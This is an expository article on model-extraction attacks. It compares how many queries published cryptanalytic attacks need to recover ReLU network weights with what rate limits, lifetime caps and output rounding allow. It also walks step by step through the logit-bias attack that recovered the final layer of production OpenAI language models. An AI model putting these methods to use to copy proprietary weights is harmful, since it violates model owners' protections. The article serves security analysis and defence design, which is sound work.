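# Query counts of weight-extraction attacks compared with feasible rate limits

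## What a query is, what an attack recovers and what a rate limit restricts

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot see inside it. The attacker sends inputs and uses the answers to work out the numbers inside the model, or to build a new model that behaves much like it. Learning theorists studied versions of the problem in the early 1990s, and it became a commercial concern once companies sold predictions over the internet. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that extraction worked against the live services of Amazon and BigML, on models the researchers had trained in their own accounts. A copy saves the attacker the cost of training and can be studied at leisure, for instance to find spam that the original filter will let through.

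Limiting how many queries anyone may send looks like an obvious defence, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists strict rate limits among the conditions that substantially weaken extraction. Working out how much a particular limit helps is mostly arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong because researchers differ in how they define success and providers differ in what they count as a request.

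### A small network and its parameters

Most attacks that recover weights exactly target fully connected ReLU networks. In such a network every neuron takes in all the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a bias, and passes the sum through ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer skips the ReLU. Here is one with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

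h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)
h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5

The input (2, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 1.5. The network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias in the output layer.

Researchers write the widths of the layers in a row, so this is a 2-2-1 network. A 784-128-1 network takes 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), has 128 hidden neurons and returns one number. It has 784 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 100,480 weights and 129 biases. Published parameter counts don't always include the biases, which makes a small difference when checking the totals. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) leaves them out and gives this network's size as 100,480 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab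 and colleagues, 2024) includes them in the 935,370 parameters of its largest target.

If we hold x₂ at 2 in the small network and raise x₁ from far below zero, both neurons are inactive at first and y stays at 0.5. At x₁ = −1 the first neuron becomes active and y rises with slope 2. At x₁ = 2 the second becomes active and the slope drops to −1. The network is piecewise linear, and the points where its slope changes are its critical points. Each critical point reveals something about one neuron. At the first, the slope changes by 2 because the weight into that neuron (1) times the weight out of it (2) is 2.

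No attacker can learn the exact parameters from queries, because some changes to the parameters leave every answer the same. Doubling the weights and bias of h₁ while halving the weight that leads out of it is one such change, and swapping the order of the two neurons is another. Recovering the parameters therefore always means recovering them up to changes of this kind.

### What comes back from a query

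A query is one prediction, meaning one input and the answer to it. A single network message can contain many queries. The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined accepted batches of inputs, and Anthropic's language-model service allows up to 100,000 requests in one batch, according to its *Rate limits* documentation.

Published query counts also depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. Carlini and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the attacker knows the layer widths and can submit any vector of real numbers, and that the model computes in 64-bit arithmetic. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) makes much the same assumptions. A service that accepts only 8-bit images, or rounds its scores, reveals less per query than the attacks assume.

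*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five forms that the answer to a query can take, which later work numbers S1 to S5. The last column below gives the most information one answer can carry, for a model with ten classes and 64-bit numbers. A choice among ten labels carries at most log₂ 10 bits, and each number adds at most 64.

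| Form of answer | What the attacker reads | Ceiling per answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1, label only | the winning class | 3.3 bits |
| S2, label and score | the winning class and its probability | 67 bits |
| S3, top-k scores (here k = 3) | three classes and their probabilities | about 200 bits |
| S4, all scores | ten probabilities, which sum to one | 576 bits |
| S5, logits | ten raw scores | 640 bits |

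With two classes, a label gives one bit of information. Suppose the 2-2-1 network reports only whether y is positive. Along the line described above, the answer is "positive" on both sides of both kinks and changes only at x₁ = 8.5, where y crosses zero. That point lies on the decision boundary and gives no direct information about either neuron. An attacker who knows it lies between 0 and 16 can halve the interval with each query, and needs 24 queries to locate it to within a millionth. With numeric outputs, queries at any two points beyond x₁ = 2 determine the straight line and therefore the crossing.

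Counting bits also gives a minimum number of queries for any attack. To determine 100,480 weights to 25 binary digits each, the attacker needs about 2.5 million bits (slightly fewer, given the harmless changes above). That takes at least 2.5 million queries if each returns a one-bit label, but could in principle take about 39,000 if each returns a single 64-bit score. Real attacks that use numeric outputs need far more queries than this minimum, because most of the digits repeat what the attacker already knows. For example, within one linear piece of a network with d inputs, d + 1 well-chosen answers determine all the others.

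Logistic regression applies a fixed squashing function to a single linear function, so an attack only has to recover that linear function. When the service returned confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues recovered it exactly by solving equations from d + 1 queries. Their label-only attacks on somewhat more complex models needed up to 100 times as many queries as the equation-solving attacks. Ito and colleagues note that adding the same function to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, changes no label, so no number of label-only queries can determine the logits.

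### Three things an attacker may want

The most demanding goal is functionally equivalent extraction, a copy that gives the original's output on every input. Since computers round, the 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov states it with two tolerances. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest error the attacker tolerates, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. Two labels either match or differ, with no size of error to measure, so Ito and colleagues instead require the two models to give the same label with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

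That is formally the same quantity as agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. It depends heavily on the choice of inputs, since agreement on photographs is very different from agreement on random noise. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues report separate error rates for test data and for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

The easiest goal is accuracy on the task. A thief who wants a working digit reader would rather it did not repeat the original's mistakes. If the original is right on 90% of test images, a model that is right on all of them agrees with it on only 90%. Two models that are each right on 90% may agree on as few as 80%.

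Training a copy on a model's answers works well for achieving accuracy but poorly for exact copying. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on its own answers while controlling the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test images, even when they used its random seeds, and on at most about 66% of uniformly random inputs. The researchers argue that no learning-based attack is well suited to reproducing every answer a model gives.

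Comparing query counts across these goals is therefore misleading. Cryptographers write large counts as powers of two: 2^10 is 1,024, 2^20 is about a million and 2^30 is about a billion. Adding one to the exponent doubles the count, and adding 3.3 multiplies it by ten. Exponents can be fractions (2^21.5 is about 3 million), and small errors have negative exponents (2^−25 is about 3 in 100 million). Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used 2^21.5 queries on the 784-128-1 network and recovered the weights to many decimal places without any images. Jagielski and colleagues used only 250 queries, about 12,000 times fewer, to reach 95.8% accuracy on photographed house numbers, but their attack produced a classifier nearly as accurate as the original rather than precise weights, and it relied on a large stock of unlabelled images.

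A functionally equivalent copy of a network can take far more queries to extract than a copy that agrees with the original on almost every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with a single hidden layer of 3k neurons need on the order of p^k queries for functionally equivalent extraction, where p is the number of values each input can take. Such a network returns zero except on a p^−k fraction of its inputs. A copy that always returns zero would therefore match it almost everywhere without any queries, but a functionally equivalent copy requires the attacker to find the exceptions. With 8-bit pixels and k = 4, that takes about 4 billion queries.

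The same problem arises with language models, where success can be measured in even more ways. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives six attacks the same query budget and reports separately on the copy's capability, its behavioural similarity to the original and the quality of its output. A query count means little unless it is reported with the goal, the output form and the test inputs.

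### A remote service and a device in the attacker's hands

A remote prediction service runs the model on the provider's machines, so the provider can count or refuse every query. The attacker holds an account, often pays per query, and sees only what the interface returns.

Developers also put models on phones, wearables and vehicles for privacy, speed and bandwidth, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues explain in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). The attacker may then own the machine. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a local attacker may see code, parameters, memory and intermediate values that a cloud service would never expose. An attacker who owns the machine can read weights in ordinary memory without querying the model, so query counts matter only once secure hardware hides the weights.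 *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes such hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, as isolating chosen code and data even from privileged software on the same machine.

Running a whole network inside secure hardware can slow it by a factor of up to 50, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore often protect only a shielded block and run the rest on the device's graphics processor. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) assume that an attacker on such a system cannot get inside the secure hardware but controls everything else: the operating system, the memory, the graphics processor, and all traffic across the boundary, which the attacker can read and alter.

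This changes what a query is, because the attacker can feed inputs directly to the shielded block and read its output without going through the whole model. The relevant output is then the one at the block's boundary. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them returned only a label, which supports their assumption of label-only outputs for the model as a whole. A block in the middle of a network outputs numbers instead, though some designs mask them first.

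Zhang and colleagues also assume that the number of queries the attacker makes is less than 1% of the training set's size, and Zhou and colleagues use a similar figure. For a training set of 50,000 images, that is under 500 queries. The phone's owner can make far more queries than that unless something on the phone blocks them.

### Rates, bursts and lifetime caps

A rate limit is a ceiling on queries per unit of time for one account or device. A common way to enforce one is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens per second. Each query removes one token, and the system refuses or delays any query that finds the bucket empty. (These tokens are permits, unrelated to the fragments of text that language models process.) The size b is the burst allowance, the number of queries that someone who has been idle may send at once. In any period of t seconds, then,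 one account can make at most

b + r·t queries.

The internet standard *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) gives the same rule for network traffic, with bytes in place of queries. With b = 100 and r = 10 per second, an account can get at most 700 queries through in the first minute and 864,100 in a day, so the burst hardly matters over long periods.

Anthropic uses a token bucket but sets its limits per organization, so an attacker gains nothing from a second key in the same organization. It also limits text volume and monthly spending, and r depends on whichever limit the attacker reaches first. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*, the manual for Amazon's request gateway, describes its throttles and quotas as best-effort targets rather than guaranteed ceilings.

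Leaving the burst aside, an attack that needs Q queries, spread over k accounts or devices that each allow r queries per second, takes

T = Q / (r × k) seconds.

If Q = 2^20 and r = 10, one account needs about 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours, and ten accounts need just under three hours. A burst allowance of 100 would save each account ten seconds. The formula assumes that the attacker runs at the limit day and night, that all k accounts or devices use the same parameters, and that the work splits evenly. Some work cannot be split. Each input in the halving search above depends on the previous answer, so its 24 queries must run in sequence, although an attacker can run thousands of such searches in parallel.

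A lifetime cap limits the total number of queries that an account or device may make, so an attacker cannot get around it by waiting. An attack that needs Q queries under a cap of C requires at least Q / C accounts or devices. For 2^20 queries and a cap of 100,000, that is at least eleven. A monthly quota, by contrast, refills, so over a year it acts as a slow rate limit.

Android has a precedent for lifetime caps, though for cryptographic keys rather than models. Its source code, in the e Foundation's copy, defines a usage limit after which any further attempt to use the key must fail. Wu (2021), in *Limited use key*, added files that show app developers whether a device's key hardware can enforce a limit of any size, only a limit of one use, or no limit.

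## Query counts when the model returns numbers

When a model returns raw scores or probabilities, the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The best-documented method, the differential attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020, recovers the network one layer at a time, starting from the input. Most later attacks on numeric outputs reuse its steps.

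### Finding a critical point

The attacker draws a random line through the input space and looks for critical points, where the slope of the output changes. To find one within an interval, Carlini and colleagues measure the output and its slope at both ends (four queries), extend the two straight lines until they meet, and use a fifth query to check that the model returns the predicted value at the meeting point. This takes fewer queries than repeatedly halving the interval, which needs at least one more query for each extra binary digit of precision.

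The 2-2-1 network from the previous section, y = 2·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) − 3·max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 0.5, shows how this works. With x₂ held at 2, on the interval from x₁ = −3 to x₁ = 1, the output follows the line y = 0.5 at the left end and y = 2x₁ + 2.5 at the right end. These lines meet at x₁ = −1, where both equal 0.5. The model also returns 0.5 there, so this is a critical point.

On the interval from −3 to 5, the line at the right end is 8.5 − x₁, which meets the flat line at x₁ = 8, outside the interval. More than one neuron must switch within the interval, so the attacker halves it and tries again. Several kinks could line up so that a wrong answer passes the check, but the researchers found this to be rare.

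### Measuring one neuron

At a critical point x*, the attacker takes a small step ε forwards and backwards along one input and computes a second difference:

[f(x* + εeᵢ) + f(x* − εeᵢ) − 2f(x*)] / ε = v·|wᵢ|

Here eᵢ is a step of length one along input i, wᵢ is the neuron's weight on that input, and v is the weight leading out of the neuron. In a deeper network, v is the combined effect of everything after the neuron. Each of the other neurons stays either on or off throughout, so their contributions are linear and cancel.

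In the example, with ε = 0.1, the result at the critical point (−1, 2) is 2 for both inputs. At (2, 2), where the second neuron switches, it is −3 for both. Each neuron's two weights are therefore equal in size. To compare their signs, the attacker steps along both inputs at once. At the first point the result is 4, the sum of the two separate results, so the first neuron's weights have the same sign. At the second point it is 0, so the second neuron's weights have opposite signs. The true weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

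Dividing each result by the first one removes v and requires no queries. Computing the bias also requires no queries, because the neuron's input is exactly zero at x*, which gives b = −w·x*.

With d inputs, the attacker needs d second differences for the sizes and d − 1 for the signs. The working version of the attack measures a slope on each side of the critical point, which takes four queries per difference. For 784 inputs, this takes 1,567 × 4 = 6,268 queries per critical point. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly this count from running the step on its own.

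### Why the total grows with neurons times inputs

An attacker searching along random lines cannot choose which neuron to hit, so neurons already measured keep turning up. The attacker recognises a repeat only after measuring it. Some repeats are useful in a network with several hidden layers, where two matching measurements confirm that a neuron belongs to the first layer, since measuring a deeper neuron this way gives inconsistent results. If every neuron is equally likely to turn up, the number of critical points needed to find all N neurons grows like N·ln N.

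In practice the number of repeats is small. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovered first layers of 8 to 64 neurons from about 27 to 200 critical points, or roughly three per neuron.

Each neuron takes three measurements of about 8d queries each, or about 24d queries in total. A neuron with d inputs has d weights, so this is about 24 queries per weight. The search for critical points adds little when d is large, because five queries is a small number compared with 6,268.

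The estimate is rough because it omits a later step that refines the recovered weights, but it fits the published totals well. The attack took 2^19.2 queries (about 602,000, or 24 per weight) on a 784-32-1 network and 2^21.5 (about 2.97 million, or 30 per weight) on a 784-128-1 network. Quadrupling the number of neurons multiplied the queries by 4.9, as expected if repeats take up a slightly larger share of the queries in wider layers.

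### Signs and deeper layers

The measurements leave each neuron's overall sign undetermined. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights and its bias by −1 doesn't move its critical points, but it swaps the active and inactive sides, which changes the network's outputs.

If the layer is no wider than the input, the attacker can usually find each neuron's sign with two queries. The attacker computes inputs that move that neuron's value slightly up or down and leave the others unchanged, and only the move to the active side changes the output. For wider layers, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs on the attacker's own computer. The number of queries still grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations, so computing time rather than queries stopped the original attack from scaling.

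Once the attacker knows a layer completely, they can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the rest of the network. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off the layer. The attacker then repeats the attack on the next layer. The final layer is linear, so extracting it takes only n + 1 queries if it has n inputs and one output.

Deeper layers take more queries per weight. The attacker can no longer change one input to the layer at a time, and instead steps in many random directions and solves a system of equations. On average, half of the previous layer's neurons are off at any given input, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore has to find several critical points of the same neuron under different conditions and combine the partial results. They do this by following the surface these points form across the input space, past the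 places where earlier neurons bend it. Carlini and colleagues cut the queries for this step by several orders of magnitude by choosing the direction of travel carefully instead of at random.

### The 2020 counts and queries per weight

The 2020 paper compares the differential attack with two earlier ones. Jagielski and colleagues' attack targeted networks with one hidden layer. The attack in David Rolnick and Konrad Körding's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, also from 2020, targeted deeper ones. The worst-case error below is an upper bound on how much the copy's output can differ from the original's.

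| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Queries per weight | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 12 | 2^4.5 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | differential | 2^19.2 | 24 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 12 | 2^5.1 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | differential | 2^21.5 | 30 | 2^−24.7 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^22 | 20,000 | 2^−3.4 |
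| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | differential | 2^16.0 | 312 | 2^−38.0 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^25 | – | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | differential | 2^17.1 | 227 | 2^−38.7 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | differential | 2^17.8 | 206 | 2^−23.4 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | differential | 2^18.5 | 92 | 2^−40.4 |

The original table lists 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layers hold 200 + 400 + 20 = 620 weights. Dividing by 420 instead of 620 would raise the network's queries per weight from 227 to 334.

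According to the paper's abstract, the differential attack needs 100 times fewer queries than prior work. That is true only of the deeper networks, where it used 64 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's attack on the 10-10-10-1 network and about 240 times fewer on the 10-20-20-1 network, though the older attack failed in all ten attempts on the latter. On networks with one hidden layer, the differential attack used two to two and a half times as many queries as the older one but was more precise. A worst-case error of 2^4.5 is about 23 units of output, too large for an exact copy, while 2^−27.4 is less than a hundred-millionth of a unit.

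Queries per weight fall from about 300 to about 24 as the networks get larger, so the figure for a tiny network is a poor guide to a big one. Part of the reason is probably that measuring a neuron with 10 inputs takes only 76 queries, so the queries spent finding its critical point are not negligible by comparison. The smaller networks in the table are also deeper, and deeper layers take extra work.

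### What later attacks did to the count

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, reran the 2020 attack on networks of three of the same shapes. It took 2^18.8 queries instead of 2^17.1 on 10-20-20-1, 2^18.2 instead of 2^17.8 on 40-20-10-10-1, and 2^19.4 instead of 2^18.5 on 80-40-20-1. Nominally the same attack thus needed 1.3 to 3.2 times as many queries. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons, for example between models trained on real and on random data, or between models of different sizes. A factor of two or three between papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

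Shen and colleagues' own work drops the assumption that the attacker knows the number and widths of the layers. Their attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and looks for evidence that the guess is right. For example, if the guess is too large by three, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The attacker can reuse most critical points from one guess to the next, which limits the extra queries. This method took between 2 and 4.6 times as many queries as their rerun of the original attack, even though they gave the new method the correct neuron signs. A second method, which works only when layers do not widen, took slightly fewer queries than the rerun. Hiding the architecture therefore adds very little protection.

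Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, extended the attack to networks whose neurons let negative values through, multiplied by a learned slope, instead of blocking them. They also attacked models that return probabilities rather than raw scores. The attacker can undo most of that conversion, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores:

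ln(qᵢ / qⱼ) = yᵢ − yⱼ

This difference is piecewise linear, so the attack works on it as before. If the model returns only its top few classes, the attacker has to find two starting points whose returned classes have at least two in common, which takes more queries.

| Network | Weights | Setting | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-40-1 | 31,400 | learned slopes; Chen and colleagues | 2^21.2 to 2^21.5 | 77 to 93 |
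| 784-60-1 | 47,100 | learned slopes; Chen and colleagues | 2^22.1 | 95 |
| 784-10-10 | 7,940 | learned slopes, all ten probabilities; Chen and colleagues | 2^19.8 | 113 |
| 784-10-10 | 7,940 | learned slopes, top two probabilities; Chen and colleagues | 2^21.3 | 318 |
| 40-50-60-10 | 5,600 | unknown architecture; Shen and colleagues | 2^22.5 | 1,059 |
| 784-64-64-10 | 54,912 | unknown architecture; Shen and colleagues | 2^23.0 to 2^23.7 | 153 to 248 |

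When the 784-10-10 network returned two probabilities instead of ten, the attack needed less than three times as many queries. For a 20-10-10 network, Chen and colleagues report results for three or more probabilities but none for two. They warn that the attack can still fail.

The largest target in this line of work, a network trained to classify small photographs, has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the need to try all 2^256 combinations of signs. Their main method makes a small change to the input, chosen to move one neuron much more than the others. If the neuron is active, the change passes through and the output moves more than if it is inactive. They repeat this test at 200 critical points per neuron and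 infer the neuron's sign from the combined results.

Their headline result is a running time of 32 minutes on 256 processor cores for recovering only the signs. Two queries at each of 200 points, for each of the 1,536 neurons in the six middle layers, would come to at least 600,000 queries, plus those needed to find the points. Recovering the weights would take far more. At the 24 to 250 queries per weight seen on the larger networks above, 1.2 million weights would need very roughly 30 million to 300 million queries. This is an extrapolation, and the pattern may not hold for eight layers.

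Depth may cause problems that extra queries don't easily fix. Chen and colleagues, citing Foerster and colleagues, report that the sign method commonly gets some neurons wrong and that sampling more critical points often doesn't help. Chen and colleagues also found that with 784 inputs and two hidden layers, the step that refines the weights failed for some neurons, which prevented recovery of the next layer. They saw the same failure in ordinary ReLU networks, although Shen and colleagues later recovered the 784-64-64-10 network in full.

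A single critical point may also provide too few independent equations to determine a deep neuron's weights. According to Abad and colleagues, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu et al., 2026) solves this by combining equations from several critical points of the same neuron. This makes deeper networks recoverable but requires more measurements per neuron.

The number of queries per measurement, on the other hand, looks easy to cut. Abad and colleagues measure the full slope of the output at one point on each side of the critical point. Each side takes d + 1 queries for d inputs, so a network with 784 inputs needs 2 × 785 = 1,570 queries per neuron instead of 6,268. This reduction doesn't depend on the model returning several numbers. A variant that used only one output also needed 1,570 queries and recovered the weights almost perfectly in 64-bit arithmetic. The extra outputs improve accuracy when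 the arithmetic is less precise. The researchers tested only this step, on networks with one hidden layer. If the reduction carried over to a whole attack, the 24 to 30 queries per weight would fall to between six and eight.

Defenders have tried to raise the count by changing how they train the model. Kurian and Aysu published a method called TraintoDefend in 2025 that encourages neurons in a layer to have similar weights, hoping that they will switch together and be harder to measure separately. Existing attacks did not succeed against it within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons rarely switched together at the small steps that attackers use. The attack had failed because its sorting rule mistook similar neurons for the same one, and the defence had not changed the information in the model's answers. With a better rule, Wu and colleagues recovered the whole first layer of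 all six protected networks they tested, using the 27 to 200 critical points mentioned above.

### 64-bit arithmetic, 16-bit models and rounded answers

These counts depend on 64-bit arithmetic and unrounded answers, because a second difference subtracts numbers that are almost equal. Near 1, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10^−16 apart, while neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. A step of 10^−5 usually doesn't change a 16-bit output, so the attacker reads zero or a spurious jump.

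Even at 64-bit precision, small errors grow from layer to layer. The first layer is accurate to about one part in a million and the second to about one in ten thousand, and the attack on the third fails completely. Carlini and colleagues therefore added a refinement step. They use the partly recovered network to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, query the model nearby to find where they really are, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. It takes about as many new critical points per neuron as the neuron has inputs, so the query count again grows with the number of neurons times the inputs per neuron.

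Abad and colleagues tested the effect of running the model itself at lower precision. At 64 and 32 bits, at least 97% of the attempted crossings of a single neuron were usable. At 16 bits, this fell to 2.4% for random weights and 1.1% for trained ones, so an attacker would need roughly 40 to 90 attempts for each usable crossing. Even with usable crossings, the best of six methods typically recovered a direction about 48 degrees away from the true one on trained weights, so sending more queries of the same kind would not make the attack work.

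This matters for devices, where 16-bit arithmetic is common. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attack applies without modification to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, because these are a special case of fully connected networks. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues study models of the kind that run on cameras and drones. They conclude that the published attacks don't apply to their larger convolutional networks, pointing to the 16-bit arithmetic and to layers that widen. The two positions are compatible because the first is about the network's mathematics and the second is about the hardware's precision.

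Storing weights at low precision is not enough to stop the attack, however. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a model's weights to 16 bits but kept the arithmetic at 64 bits, and the original attack still worked almost perfectly. It broke down only when the weights were rounded to 8 bits. The attack needs high-precision outputs, which a model with low-precision weights can still produce.

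Rounding the answers themselves works much better against the original 2020 attack. With N-bit rounding, the model returns the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N). The attack succeeded in eight of nine trials at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or below. At 32 bits, rounding changes the average answer by about one part in ten billion, which no user would notice.

Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to take the largest step that stays within one linear piece, instead of the smallest possible step. The attacker counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. If the count is at least 64, the error in the slope is at most about 1.5%. This version succeeded in five of six trials at 18 bits and in one of six at 16 bits.

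The standard for success here is much looser than in 2020. The researchers count an extraction as useful if the copy's average error is below 50%. At 32 bits the best copies were off by about 0.01%, and at 20 bits by less than 10%.

The adapted attack also needs more measurements, collecting about 200 candidate sets of weights for hidden layers of 10 or 20 neurons, or 10 to 20 per neuron instead of about three. Each set takes at least two queries per network input, so a 40-20-1 network needs at least 16,000 queries, or about 20 per weight. This excludes the attempts to find the right step size and the many probes that reveal nothing new. Moderate rounding therefore makes extraction take more queries and give less exact weights, but doesn't prevent it.

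Rounding to 16 bits stopped the adapted attack in five of six trials and changed the answers by about five parts in a million, which would harm few applications. These results suggest that rounding is close to a free defence, although the paper's title says it is not free. The better reason to doubt the defence is that extraction has not been proven to fail at 16 bits or below. The same researchers report a preliminary success at 8 bits on a 10-15-15-1 network, and an attacker who gets no useful digits can still use attacks that need only the label.

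### The last layer of a production language model

None of the attacks above comes close to recovering a whole commercial language model, which has billions of parameters and uses components other than ReLU layers. The final layer is a much easier target because it is linear. It multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce one score for every token, or fragment of text, in the vocabulary. Attacking it doesn't require critical points, and so doesn't require 64-bit answers.

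Whatever the vocabulary size, every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of the model's final weight matrix, where h is the model's hidden dimension. If an attacker collects more than h lists from different prompts, only h of them will be linearly independent, which reveals h. The lists also reveal the matrix itself, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation that the attacker cannot determine with any number of queries. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to attack live OpenAI models.

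The service returned probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to the score of any token. The attacker could push four new tokens and one fixed reference token into the top five, and so read four new scores with each query. Reading the scores for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens therefore takes about 12,600 queries per prompt. OpenAI's ada model turned out to have h = 1,024 and its babbage model h = 2,048, so by this arithmetic the attack takes about 13 million queries for ada and 26 million for babbage.

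The researchers recovered both matrices for less than $20. The queries were short and cheap, and each returned four useful numbers, so the attack needed about a quarter of a query per weight. They also found h for the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. One fix the paper proposes is to refuse any request that both sets a bias and asks for probabilities. The attack then takes more queries but still works, because an attacker who can set a bias can adjust it until the returned token changes, and so work out each score from the returned tokens alone.

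## Query counts when the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can still recover a network's weights, but needs far more queries than with numeric outputs. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues recovered weights this way from trained networks with several hidden layers, which they believe no one had done before. The networks had only about 14,000 weights each, but the attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six. Almost all of these queries were used to find and measure bends in the decision boundary.

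### Bends in the decision boundary

Labels have no slope to measure, and the model usually returns the same label on both sides of a critical point, so the attacker doesn't detect it. The attacker can locate only the decision boundary, and a single point on it gives no direct information about any neuron.

The shape of the decision boundary depends on the neurons, though. The boundary is flat within one linear piece of the network and usually changes direction where it enters the next. Each bend is therefore an intersection point, meaning a point on the decision boundary that is also a critical point of some neuron. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 label-only attack collects these bends and uses them in place of ordinary critical points.

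Suppose the 2-2-1 network from the earlier sections, y = 2·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) − 3·max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 0.5, returns only whether y is positive. Its decision boundary consists of two rays. One follows x₁ − x₂ = 1/6, where the first neuron is inactive, and the other follows x₁ = 5x₂ − 1.5, where it is active. They meet at (7/12, 5/12), which is on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where the first neuron switches. An attacker who follows the boundary to this point has found a critical point using only labels.

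One bend gives a point on the neuron's line but not the line's direction, so it isn't enough to recover the neuron. For example, replacing 2·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) with max(1.8x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.3, 0) turns the line but leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so every label stays the same. The attacker needs a second bend from the same neuron, and this network doesn't have one.

The second neuron is even harder to find. It switches between active and inactive on the line x₁ = x₂, where y is always at least 0.5, so its critical points never touch the decision boundary. It is active everywhere along the boundary, so it never causes a bend. In larger networks, a neuron's critical points usually intersect the boundary in many places, but some neurons behave like this one, and they matter a great deal in deep networks.

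### From a bend to a neuron's weights

The attack starts with two random inputs that get different labels. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between them to find a point on the boundary, which takes about 47 queries for a precision of 10^−14. The attacker then takes a small random step and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby. The line through the two points runs along the boundary while the boundary is flat, so the attacker follows the line until the labels show that the boundary bends away from it.

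The attacker then measures the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend, one input coordinate at a time. They take a tiny step off the boundary along one input, then search along another input for the distance back to it. In the example, a step of 0.1 along x₁ from the second ray requires a step of 0.02 along x₂ to return, so the direction perpendicular to that ray is (1, −5), up to scale. A network with 784 inputs requires 783 such searches on each side of the bend, and each search takes dozens of queries.

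With d inputs, the two flat pieces of boundary meet in a set of dimension d − 2, and every point in that set is a critical point of the neuron. In three dimensions, the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a plane, and the attacker knows one line in it. Many planes contain that line, but a second bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere usually gives a different line, which fixes the plane and therefore the neuron's weights, up to scale and sign. The attacker therefore usually needs only two intersection points for each first-layer neuron.

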